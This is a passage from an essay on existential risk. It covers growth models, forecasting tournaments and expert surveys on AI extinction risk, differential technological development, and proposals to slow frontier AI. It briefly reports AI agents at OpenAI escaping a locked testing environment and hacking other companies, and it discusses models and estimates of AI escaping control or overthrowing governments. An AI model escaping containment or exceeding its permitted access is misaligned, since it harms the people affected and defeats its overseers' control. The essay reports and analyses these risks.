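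Protective technology can be dangerous too. A system that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it, and Ord has argued against developing such systems for this reason.

Thorstad leaves out the possibility that AI might end the time of perils, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other danger. He says the subject is too large for his paper, but the omission is serious because many people who expect high risk this century think AI will determine whether humanity survives. A single authority could also become the permanent tyranny that critics of Bostrom's surveillance system fear.

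His constant rate of risk is not a neutral starting point either. High estimates of existential risk usually refer to this century, and much of that risk comes from particular technologies expected to arrive in it. Someone who puts the risk from the AI transition at 15 per cent has no reason to add another 15 per cent for every later century, unless they also expect a series of equally dangerous inventions.

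One also does not have to be confident that the risk will fall. If there is only a 1 per cent chance that the perils last two centuries and give way to a risk of 0.01 per cent per century, halving this century's risk still gains about eight centuries on average. This reply works only for those willing to let a small chance of a very long future decide the matter. Others can appeal to the interests of people already alive, since cutting a 20 per cent risk of extinction to 10 per cent would save some 800 million of them on average, whatever happens in later centuries. Thorstad accepts that some efforts may be worthwhile on those grounds alone, but he disputes the claim that reducing existential risk is astronomically more important than anything else.

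### Why faster growth could make humanity safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic reason to expect the risk to fall, and conclude that speeding up technology will often help. They begin with state risk, which in their model depends on the level of technology. Humanity passes through each level of technology once, and the danger it faces there is the yearly risk multiplied by the years it stays. Moving twice as fast halves the time, and so halves the danger. If *A* is the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly risk at that level and *s*(A) the speed of progress, the total over all levels is

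X = ∫ δ(A)/s(A) dA,

and the chance of surviving for ever is e^(−X).

If the yearly risk falls quickly enough in the long run, *X* is finite and a burst of progress lowers it. If the risk never falls enough, *X* is infinite and catastrophe is certain at any speed, so a temporary burst does no harm. Stopping is the worst choice here, because if the yearly risk stays fixed above zero, catastrophe eventually becomes certain. Going backwards is little better, because even if humanity was safer in 1924, a civilisation returned to that point would have to live through the nuclear standoff again.

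This does not show that the risk will fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument that it will relies on people's willingness to pay for safety. In their model, new technology makes the world both richer and more dangerous, and a planner can reduce the danger by giving up some consumption, for instance by banning a risky process or paying for pandemic monitoring. While people are poor, extra income is worth so much to them that the planner accepts the risk. As they grow richer, extra income matters less and they have more to lose, so the planner gives up a growing share of consumption for safety. The yearly risk rises and then falls, as pollution does on a Kuznets curve.

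Economists use a number, γ, to measure how fast the value of extra income falls as income rises. When someone's income doubles, an extra pound becomes worth half as much to them if γ is 1, and a quarter as much if γ is 2. Humanity has a chance of surviving indefinitely in this model only if γ is greater than 1, which many economists think it is. A society must also be able to make itself safer by spending all its new wealth on safety and keeping its old standard of living.

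In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main illustration, γ is 1.5, and the yearly risk is now 0.1 per cent and rises until about 2049. Humanity has a 65 per cent chance of surviving from today onwards. A sudden leap ten years ahead would skip a decade with a total risk of about 1.1 per cent, raising the chance of survival to 65.7 per cent. They chose some of these inputs to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 per cent is not a forecast.

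Expecting faster growth can also make people more careful today, because it gives them a better future to protect.

### When the argument for speed fails

Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of this model for attributing risk to consumption, while most people who fear AI or engineered diseases attribute it to technology. In the 2024 version better technology raises the risk directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers him. His other objection is harder to answer. In the model, a planner chooses the best policy for the whole world, but real governments bear the full burden of their own precautions and receive only part of the benefit, so each would rather leave the work to others.

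Fear of rivals makes this worse. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an online discussion of an early draft, Carl Shulman objected that states may build dangerous weapons to avoid being conquered, however rich they are. The nuclear arms race supports his objection, since the superpowers became much richer during the Cold War and still built tens of thousands of warheads. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting enough policy failure would overturn their conclusion.

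They also give a case in which going faster is fatal. In it, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, so that after *t* years they have divided the danger from technology by (1 + t)². If the danger before safety measures grows as (1 + t)^0.5, humanity has about a 14 per cent chance of surviving for ever. If it grows as (1 + t)^1.5, catastrophe is certain. Growth therefore makes people safer only if protection speeds up too. For the same reason, their argument doesn't support speeding up one dangerous technology or leaving it unregulated.

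Transition risk is the most important exception. Suppose people will carry out a hundred risky experiments. If each experiment is equally dangerous whenever it happens, doubling the pace doubles the yearly risk and halves the number of years, so the total risk stays the same. If haste makes each one more dangerous, the total rises. Good policy can offset the increase when one precaution covers many experiments, as monitoring sewage for new diseases would, but not when every laboratory needs its own equipment.

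The two kinds of risk can therefore pull in opposite directions. Suppose a technology that will make humanity safe is a century away. Until it arrives there is a 0.1 per cent state risk each year, and its arrival carries a one-time risk of 5 per cent. The total is 1 − 0.999^100 × 0.95, or 14.0 per cent. Now suppose people halve the time to 50 years, but their haste doubles the transition risk to 10 per cent. The total becomes 1 − 0.999^50 × 0.90, or 14.4 per cent. Hurrying has removed 4.6 percentage points of state risk and added 5 points of transition risk, so it does slightly more harm than good. With other state risks the best speed changes:

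| Yearly state risk | 200 years, then a 2.5% transition risk | 100 years, then 5% | 50 years, then 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 4.4% | 5.9% | 10.4% |
| 0.1% | 20.2% | 14.0% | 14.4% |
| 0.5% | 64.2% | 42.5% | 30.0% |

The safest pace changes from slow in the top row to fast in the bottom row. If one nuclear war in a hundred became an existential catastrophe, a 1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear war would add only 0.01 percentage points to the yearly existential risk. Waiting would become very risky only if other dangers added much more.

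A short delay can be worthwhile even if it makes the transition only slightly safer. If the state risk is 0.1 per cent a year, waiting one more year lowers the total risk if people use that year to cut the transition risk from 5 per cent to below 4.9 per cent. If nobody uses the year to make the technology safer, waiting only adds risk.

In a 2025 version of their paper, the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically above zero and may easily be high. But growth can be too fast if experiments become more dangerous when people do more of them at once, according to a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter. The newsletter goes too far when it draws a much simpler lesson from the economists' work: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun."

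An AI system can create new state risk as soon as it exists. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan models an AI company where the current system might escape control in any month, and each advance to a stronger system carries a further risk. Slowing down leaves the risk from the advances unchanged and adds months of exposure to the systems already in use. Delay lowers the total risk only if safety research in the meantime makes both the advances and the existing systems less dangerous, and nobody has measured how productive that research is.

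Gan calculates how a delay by a company developing powerful systems might reduce the risk of catastrophe, using assumptions largely taken from a forecasting group. If the company goes at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. It could instead put all its computing power into safety research at first, then follow its original development path later. Because its computing power doubles every six months, after a year's delay it could follow that path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and use many of the rest for safety. In one version of this plan the risk is 8 per cent, although customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received over five years. The size of the improvement depends on those assumptions, but the calculation shows why spending a year on safety research is very different from simply stopping for a year.

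### Weighing survival against prosperity

A society that cared only about survival would choose whichever speed gave the lowest total risk. Most people also want higher incomes and longer lives, and might accept some danger to get them. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much danger from AI would be worth accepting.

Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year, but carries a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone for each year that people use it. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times what an average person consumes in a year. The expected loss from another year of AI is therefore 6 per cent of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10 per cent. People should keep using AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, and then stop.

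When they reach that point depends on γ. If γ is 1, life becomes more valuable only slowly as people grow richer, so they should use AI for 40 years. They would run a one-in-three risk of extinction and, if they survived, end up 55 times richer. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57 per cent richer and would have run a risk of about 4 per cent. If the yearly danger is 2 per cent instead of 1, they should never start, because the cost is 12 per cent of consumption from the beginning.

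Jones also considers a single gamble, in which all the danger comes at the moment people adopt AI. These are the largest risks of extinction that his model would accept:

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and people live twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already have plenty gain little from more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) similarly finds that if γ is above 1, a planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth. Longer life, by contrast, is still worth a great deal to rich people.

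The high figures in the last column should be read with caution because Jones compares adopting AI now with never adopting it. If people could wait ten years and adopt a safer version, they would lose only ten years of benefits, and accepting a 29 per cent risk would look reckless. He acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety research can still lower the risk. He also treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, a view Parfit would have rejected.

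Jones uses a γ above 1 to argue for caution about AI, while Trammell and Aschenbrenner use it to argue for growth. Both results follow from the idea that richer people care more about staying alive. They differ mainly because Jones assumes that a world without AI faces no existential risk, so stopping AI development is safe. If AI would end some other danger, the case for using it is stronger than he calculates.

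In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Matt Clancy (2023) weighs a similar choice for science as a whole. He worries that scientific progress will let small groups engineer deadly viruses, and asks how many deaths this would have to cause before people should want slower science.

In Clancy's simplest version, parents can delay that danger by a year if they stop science for a year. Otherwise their child spends one more year exposed to an extra chance of death, *d*. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the parents count the loss twice, as 2*d*. The benefits of research take decades to spread round the world, so only the grandchild receives them. He estimates that a year of science improves a lifetime by about 0.13 per cent through higher income and 0.26 per cent through better health. The expected loss equals the benefit when 2*d* is 0.39 per cent,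 or when *d* is about 0.2 per cent a year.

More detailed versions give a break-even of about 0.15 per cent, or 0.12 per cent in the one he prefers. With eight billion people, 0.12 per cent is nearly ten million extra deaths a year. The forecasts he uses range from 0.002 to 0.04 per cent, so the benefits of science comfortably exceed the harm, provided civilisation survives.

In these calculations, the danger never ends once it has begun. If science would eventually end it, a year's pause would delay both its start and its end, so people would spend just as long in danger, which would strengthen the case for continuing. Clancy discusses racing through the dangerous period, but his figures concern biology and leave out the dangers of advanced AI.

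Even a small chance of extinction can reverse his result. The biology and security experts whose forecasts he uses put the yearly risk of extinction about 140 times higher than skilled general forecasters did. If the experts are right, and the long-run future is worth more than a hundred years of the world's present welfare, one version of his model implies that people should not speed up science. If the general forecasters are right, faster science is a mistake only if the long-run future is worth vastly more than that.

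## Putting a number on the risk

Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can use past frequencies to settle the disagreement between Clancy's two groups of forecasters. People still estimate the probability, using several methods that go wrong in different ways.

### Estimating something that has never happened

The most direct method is to count similar past events. Teams of forecasters in a 2022 tournament did this for natural epidemics that kill more than 1 per cent of the world's people within five years, according to Williams, who wrote up the tournament's disease forecasts. They most often put the historical rate at 0.3 to 0.35 per cent a year, which would imply a 20 to 24 per cent chance of another by 2100.

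Counting past events ties an estimate to things that happened, but someone has to decide which events are similar enough to count. The teams' rates ranged from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent a year, or from about 7 to 32 per cent by 2100, depending on which centuries and epidemics they included. Most forecasters went below the historical rate because medicine has improved. For biological weapons, they disagreed about whether to count failed and suspected attacks. Most counted only confirmed successes, which gave a rate of zero for most of the questions. The true risk can't be zero for something people have tried to do, and, as with nuclear war, the absence of past cases only sets an upper limit on the risk.

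A model describes how the parts of a danger affect each other. It is most useful for comparing policies. Gan's model of an AI company, for example, provides better evidence that early safety research would lower the risk than it does about how large the risk is.

One can also estimate the probability of each step in a chain, given the earlier ones, and multiply the results, as Carlsmith did for AI. He gave the first four of his six premises chances of 65, 80, 40 and 65 per cent, which multiply to about 14 per cent. Critics can see which step they dispute, but modest disagreements about several steps compound. Adding ten percentage points to each of those four figures raises their product to 25 per cent, and subtracting ten lowers it to 6 per cent.

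The remaining method is to ask people. A poll can cover any danger and draws on more knowledge than one person has. It is weakest when the respondents have all read the same arguments, because asking more people doesn't correct a mistake they all share.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The most ambitious poll of this kind ran from June to October 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, recruited 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting events a year or two ahead. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone, then argued in teams and revised their forecasts. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people left alive, and a catastrophe meant more than 10 per cent of humanity dying within five years.

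Forecasts for 2100 cannot be checked in time to pay the winners, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would say, and scored higher the closer they came. They also offered prizes for well-argued explanations. The hope is that thinking carefully is the best way to predict what other careful thinkers will conclude, but the method may simply reward a good sense of common opinion.

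These are the median estimates of extinction risk by 2100, beside the figures Ord had published in *The precipice* in 2020:

| Cause | Superforecasters | Experts on that cause | Ord (existential catastrophe by 2120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% | 0.1% |
| Disease, natural or engineered | 0.012% | 1% | 3.3% |
| All causes | 1% | 6% | 17% |

Only seven experts on disease answered the final survey, so a few different answers could have changed their figure substantially. The superforecasters' estimates for the three named causes add up to less than half of their estimate for the total risk, partly because the organisers asked about the total separately and medians of separate answers need not add up. Ord's total includes a chance of about 3 per cent from human-made dangers nobody has foreseen. He meant his figures as rough magnitudes and said each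 could easily be three times too high or too low.

The ranking of risks changes for catastrophes short of extinction. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute report that superforecasters gave nuclear war a 4 per cent chance of killing a tenth of humanity by 2100 and AI about a 2 per cent chance, while the AI experts gave AI a 12 per cent chance.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither the experts nor the superforecasters materially changed the other group's views in four months of discussion. Some participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* blamed the format. One spent about 90 minutes on a single early forecast and often waited more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another commenter noted that 51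 per cent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 per cent of the superforecasters.

The format alone can't explain the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a later project in which 22 people, some worried experts and some sceptics, worked together to find questions that would resolve by 2030 and could change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent.

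The estimates also depend on who the experts were. About 42 per cent of the experts in the tournament had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which worry about existential risk is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. People who already feared extinction may have been more willing to spend months discussing it.

One reason to favour the lower figures is that, in both groups, the participants who were best at predicting others' answers gave lower risks. The top fifth of superforecasters put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.09 per cent, and the top fifth of AI experts, only five people, put it at 0.24 per cent. But superforecasters beat experts at this mainly by predicting the answers of other superforecasters, whom many of them had been debating for years. That familiarity does not necessarily make them better at predicting the future.

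### How the short-run forecasts turned out

By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions against events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group had given to the AI results that actually occurred:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
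| Score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. But both expected much faster progress in clean technology than occurred, so neither group consistently overestimated or underestimated technological change. Machines that take carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million.

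The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individual forecasters failed to beat two crude rules, one that nothing will change and one that current trends will continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts.

The misjudged pace of AI affects the long-run figures. In a survey after the tournament, some of the superforecasters estimated the risk again on the assumption that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would arrive by 2070. Their median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225 per cent in the tournament to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 per cent. So the superforecasters' estimates were low partly because they doubted that such AI would arrive by 2070. Someone who trusts them about everything except the speed of AI should probably use a figure nearer 1 per cent than 0.38.

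The results don't show which group is right about extinction. Participants who did well on the 38 questions were about as worried about the long run as those who did badly. Even waiting until 2100 would hardly help. Suppose someone thinks the true risk from AI is equally likely to be the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent or the experts' 3 per cent. If humanity survives, the chance that the superforecasters were right rises only from 50 to 50.7 per cent. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that tournaments are poorly suited to this subject because feedback is slow and good short-run substitutes are hard to find.

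### What AI researchers say when asked

Surveys are quicker and reach many more people, but respondents may spend only a minute on each answer. Müller and Bostrom (2016) questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The experts expected superintelligence within 30 years of AI reaching roughly human level, and put the chance of a bad or extremely bad result for humanity at about one in three.

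A much larger survey of 2,778 AI researchers followed in 2023. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 of them gave a probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. A few very worried people can raise the mean well above the median. For example, if nine people say 1 per cent and one says 90 per cent, the median is 1 per cent and the mean is 9.9 per cent.

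Small changes in wording also affected the answers. When the organisers asked other researchers in the survey about the same outcome caused specifically by losing control of AI, the median was 10 per cent. The outcome can't be more likely to happen in that specific way than to be caused by AI in any way, so at least some of these answers were not carefully considered estimates.

The choice of respondents can matter even more. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a version of the 2023 question and gave a mean of 50.5 per cent. The organisers had added a note asking about AI development that went "unimpeded", and people had chosen to attend, so the figure is weak evidence of opinion elsewhere. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a meeting on existential risk gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They knew the subject well,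 but many had chosen their careers because they were worried about it.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, now questions a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a recent round in which the institute asked about the risk of a catastrophe killing more than 10 per cent of people, both from any source and directly from AI. For many questions it also specified how fast AI would progress, which helps to separate disagreements about danger from disagreements about speed.

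Even specialists can misreport a panel's forecasts. According to a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, panelists predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" path. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the institute's report at first presented as the probability of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers complained.

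*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the 2023 question in November 2026. Their 10% estimate is twice the researchers' median, but it adds little evidence about the risk because the models learned from text in which people discuss these figures.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans "within the next decade" above 10 per cent (Maxwell, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*). He thought Anthropic was trying its best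 but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

Hubinger called the risk from existing models low. He worried that AI would soon improve itself, but did not explain how it would then kill everyone, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026).

Christiano, the alignment researcher, supported the warning without giving a number. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". In November, after joining OpenAI's board, he put the chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, if nobody slows down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

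### Why the figures are hard to compare

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists personal estimates that run from below 0.01 per cent, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. The people on such lists were often answering different questions. Amodei's 10 to 25 per cent, for example, is the chance he gave of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", in a remark quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

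| Source of the figure | Figure | Outcome | Period | Does it allow for people reacting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills everyone | Ten years | Not stated |
| Christiano, 2026 | 1 in 3 | AI becomes able to overthrow the government | One year | No |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Disaster for civilisation | Not stated | Not stated |
| Ord, 2020 | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI | To 2120 | Yes |
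| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people | To 2100 | Yes |

The choice of outcome alone can more than double a risk estimate. In 2023 Christiano gave a 20 per cent chance that most people would die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, and a 46 per cent chance that humanity would have irreversibly messed up its future by then.

Converting a risk estimate from one period to another requires a view about how the danger changes over time. If Hubinger's 10 per cent applied to every decade, the risk by 2100 would be about 54 per cent. If AI is instead dangerous mainly during a transition, and that transition happens in the next ten years, the risk by 2100 could be hardly more than 10 per cent.

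Assumptions about how people react cause the most confusion. Christiano's one in three is the chance that a capability arrives if nobody slows down. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50 per cent chance that developers slow down enough to prevent it this year, and a 25 per cent chance that such a system would seize power if built. The chance of a takeover from a system built this year is then about 4 per cent. An uneventful year would therefore not prove him wrong. Ord, by contrast, allowed for the possibility that humanity would start taking the risks seriously, and said his figures would otherwise have been substantially higher.

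These differences don't explain all of the disagreement. In Williams's comparison, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 0.17 per cent chance that disease would kill more than 95 per cent of people by 2100. The tournament's disease experts gave a higher chance, about 1 per cent, to extinction, even though it is a much worse outcome and so necessarily less likely. The two groups must therefore have disagreed about the risk itself.

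### Whether to give a number at all

Gold (2026) argues in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* that Hubinger's 10 per cent misleads the public, because people who hear a percentage from the head of a scientific team assume that he has data and a tested method. Epidemiologists in the Covid-19 pandemic could draw on earlier outbreaks and well-understood biology, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Gold accepts that AI poses serious risks and wants researchers to explain how things could go wrong without attaching a made-up probability.

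There is good evidence that such numbers can be close to meaningless. According to a comment on the tournament's announcement, members of the public gave extinction risks about a million times lower when the organisers asked for odds, such as one in so many, instead of percentages. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed, which seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would matter for a figure like 0.38 per cent.

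Gold's objection applies to reassuring numbers too. LeCun has no record of past extinctions to consult either, and he would need to know much more to be confident that the risk is below 0.01 per cent than to put it somewhere between 1 and 20 per cent. A very low estimate also has to allow for the chance that the argument behind it is wrong, as it does for particle colliders.

People who describe a risk without giving a number are still judging its size. One listener may take Christiano's "meaningful risk" to mean 1 per cent and another 50 per cent, and neither can tell that they disagree. Gowers (2026), a mathematician who joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute, is too uncertain to take a position on the size of the risk in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, but points out that cutting it by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives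 on average. Nobody could measure so small a change, so the calculation cannot show that the institute will succeed, but it does show that even a very small chance of extinction would be worth reducing.

Asking how high the risk would have to be to change a decision is often easier than estimating the risk itself. Suppose a delay in AI development would halve the risk of extinction but lead to a million deaths by postponing medical advances. With eight billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than it loses if the risk is above 0.025 per cent, or 1 in 4,000. Someone who accepts those assumptions but rejects the delay because the risk is unknowable is acting as though the risk were below that threshold. The tournament's superforecasters and AI experts would both support the delay, though their estimates differ by a factor of eight. If the delay led to 50 million deaths, the threshold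 would be 1.25 per cent, and the two groups would disagree.

Their answers about spending show the same thing. Asked how to divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers to reduce existential risk, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. They disagreed only about how to divide $50 billion if nobody were yet spending anything on reducing existential risk. At the end of the tournament, the superforecasters put nuclear risk first for that money.

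## Changing the order and pace of invention

People can lower a risk without agreeing on its size. They have rarely prevented an invention permanently, but they can influence which of two technologies comes first and sometimes how soon a dangerous one arrives.

### Getting the defence first

Differential technological development means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first. Bostrom recommended it in his 2002 paper on existential risks. He thought attempts to give up whole fields of technology would fail, so people should delay the dangerous applications and speed up those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For example, he wanted defences against weapons based on nanotechnology, the engineering of extremely small machines, to be ready before many independent powers had those weapons.

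The order in which technologies arrive can matter more than how fast they arrive. Suppose that in ten years an AI tool will let small groups design germs that could cause a pandemic, and that in twenty years most public buildings will have equipment that removes germs from the air. Suppose also that the chance of a global catastrophe is 1 per cent a year while only the tool exists, and 0.05 per cent a year once the equipment is in place.

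| What people do | Tool arrives | Clean air arrives | Chance of catastrophe by year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10.9% |
| Speed up both by five years | Year 5 | Year 15 | 11.1% |
| Speed up only the clean air | Year 10 | Year 15 | 6.6% |
| Delay only the tool | Year 15 | Year 20 | 6.3% |
| Speed up the clean air and delay the tool | Year 15 | Year 15 | 1.7% |

Faster progress on everything does not shorten the ten dangerous years. Closing the gap between the dangerous technology and the defense against it removes most of the risk, and it makes little difference whether people delay the technology or develop the defense sooner.

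Cryptographers have done something like this. The US standards agency published its first post-quantum encryption standards in 2024, before anyone had a quantum computer able to break the older codes. When AI companies found weaknesses in existing cryptography in 2026, banks already had the new standards to switch to.

Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues refined the idea in 2022 by distinguishing three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology itself less dangerous. For example, a company that sells DNA can check each order for the genes of known germs. Defensive technologies, such as air filters, limit the harm if something goes wrong. Substitutes provide the same benefit with less danger, as when solar power replaces coal. Substitutes may be the easiest to promote, because nobody has to give up the benefit.

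Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a defence-first version in a 2023 essay. He wanted inventors to concentrate on protection against germs, physical attack, hacking and false information. He also preferred defences that people can use without a central authority, because he feared concentrated power as well as dangerous inventions. Bostrom's system of global surveillance would protect people from dangerous inventions by concentrating power.

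The usual objection to changing the order of invention is that nobody can predict what a technology will do. Fritz Haber's method of making ammonia from nitrogen in the air now helps feed billions of people, but Germany also used it to make explosives in the First World War. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind showed how to train AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, partly to make AI safer. The technique later helped turn language models into popular products, which intensified the race to build stronger ones.

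Many tools also help both attackers and defenders. A program that finds software flaws helps whoever runs it, and a vaccine could let an attacker release a germ without fear of catching it. Even a purely defensive system can be dangerous, since a country that can shoot down missiles may be more willing to fire its own. Partly for this reason, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit their missile defences.

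These objections are strong against attempts to steer basic research decades ahead, but much weaker against installing defences that already exist. A useful test is whether a tool would still make people safer if everyone had it. Air filters pass easily, but a program that finds software flaws passes only if defenders can repair the flaws faster than attackers can use them.

### How fast AI research is accelerating

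AI may now be shortening the time available for protection to catch up with dangerous technologies. In June 2026 Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had between 2021 and 2025. If AI took over enough of this work, AI systems would design and build their own successors without human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. Anthropic said that this had not happened and might never happen, but that it could come before most institutions were ready.

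More code does not necessarily mean better models, so METR tried to measure how quickly the models were getting better. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on an index that combines many tests were rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

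METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Taken literally, this means that without AI's help, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

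The public cannot fully check these conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers, where AI does best. The acceleration is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

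Even doubling the pace of invention could do a lot of harm if safety work does not speed up too. Suppose a new generation of models arrives every twelve months, and people need eight months to find and repair its faults. They finish four months before the next generation arrives. If a generation arrives every six months and the repairs still take eight, they fall two months further behind with each generation.

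### Proposals to slow down

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two other companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week later, employees of the leading laboratories published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that more than 1,200 had signed it by the next day. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* quotes a statement from OpenAI supporting the letter.

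Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier generally. Amodei still called a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

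Under the speed limit, a company that trained a model that advances the frontier would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve later models. Anthropic itself adopted a wait of only 14 days, which it may lengthen. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic also postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Amodei said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

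Such a wait delays progress less than one might expect, because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested this using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Amodei had hoped in September that slowing down might give "an extra year or two". If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, one extra year would require a wait of nearly six months. These figures depend on the project's assumptions, but the reason the delay is so short should hold in most forecasting models.

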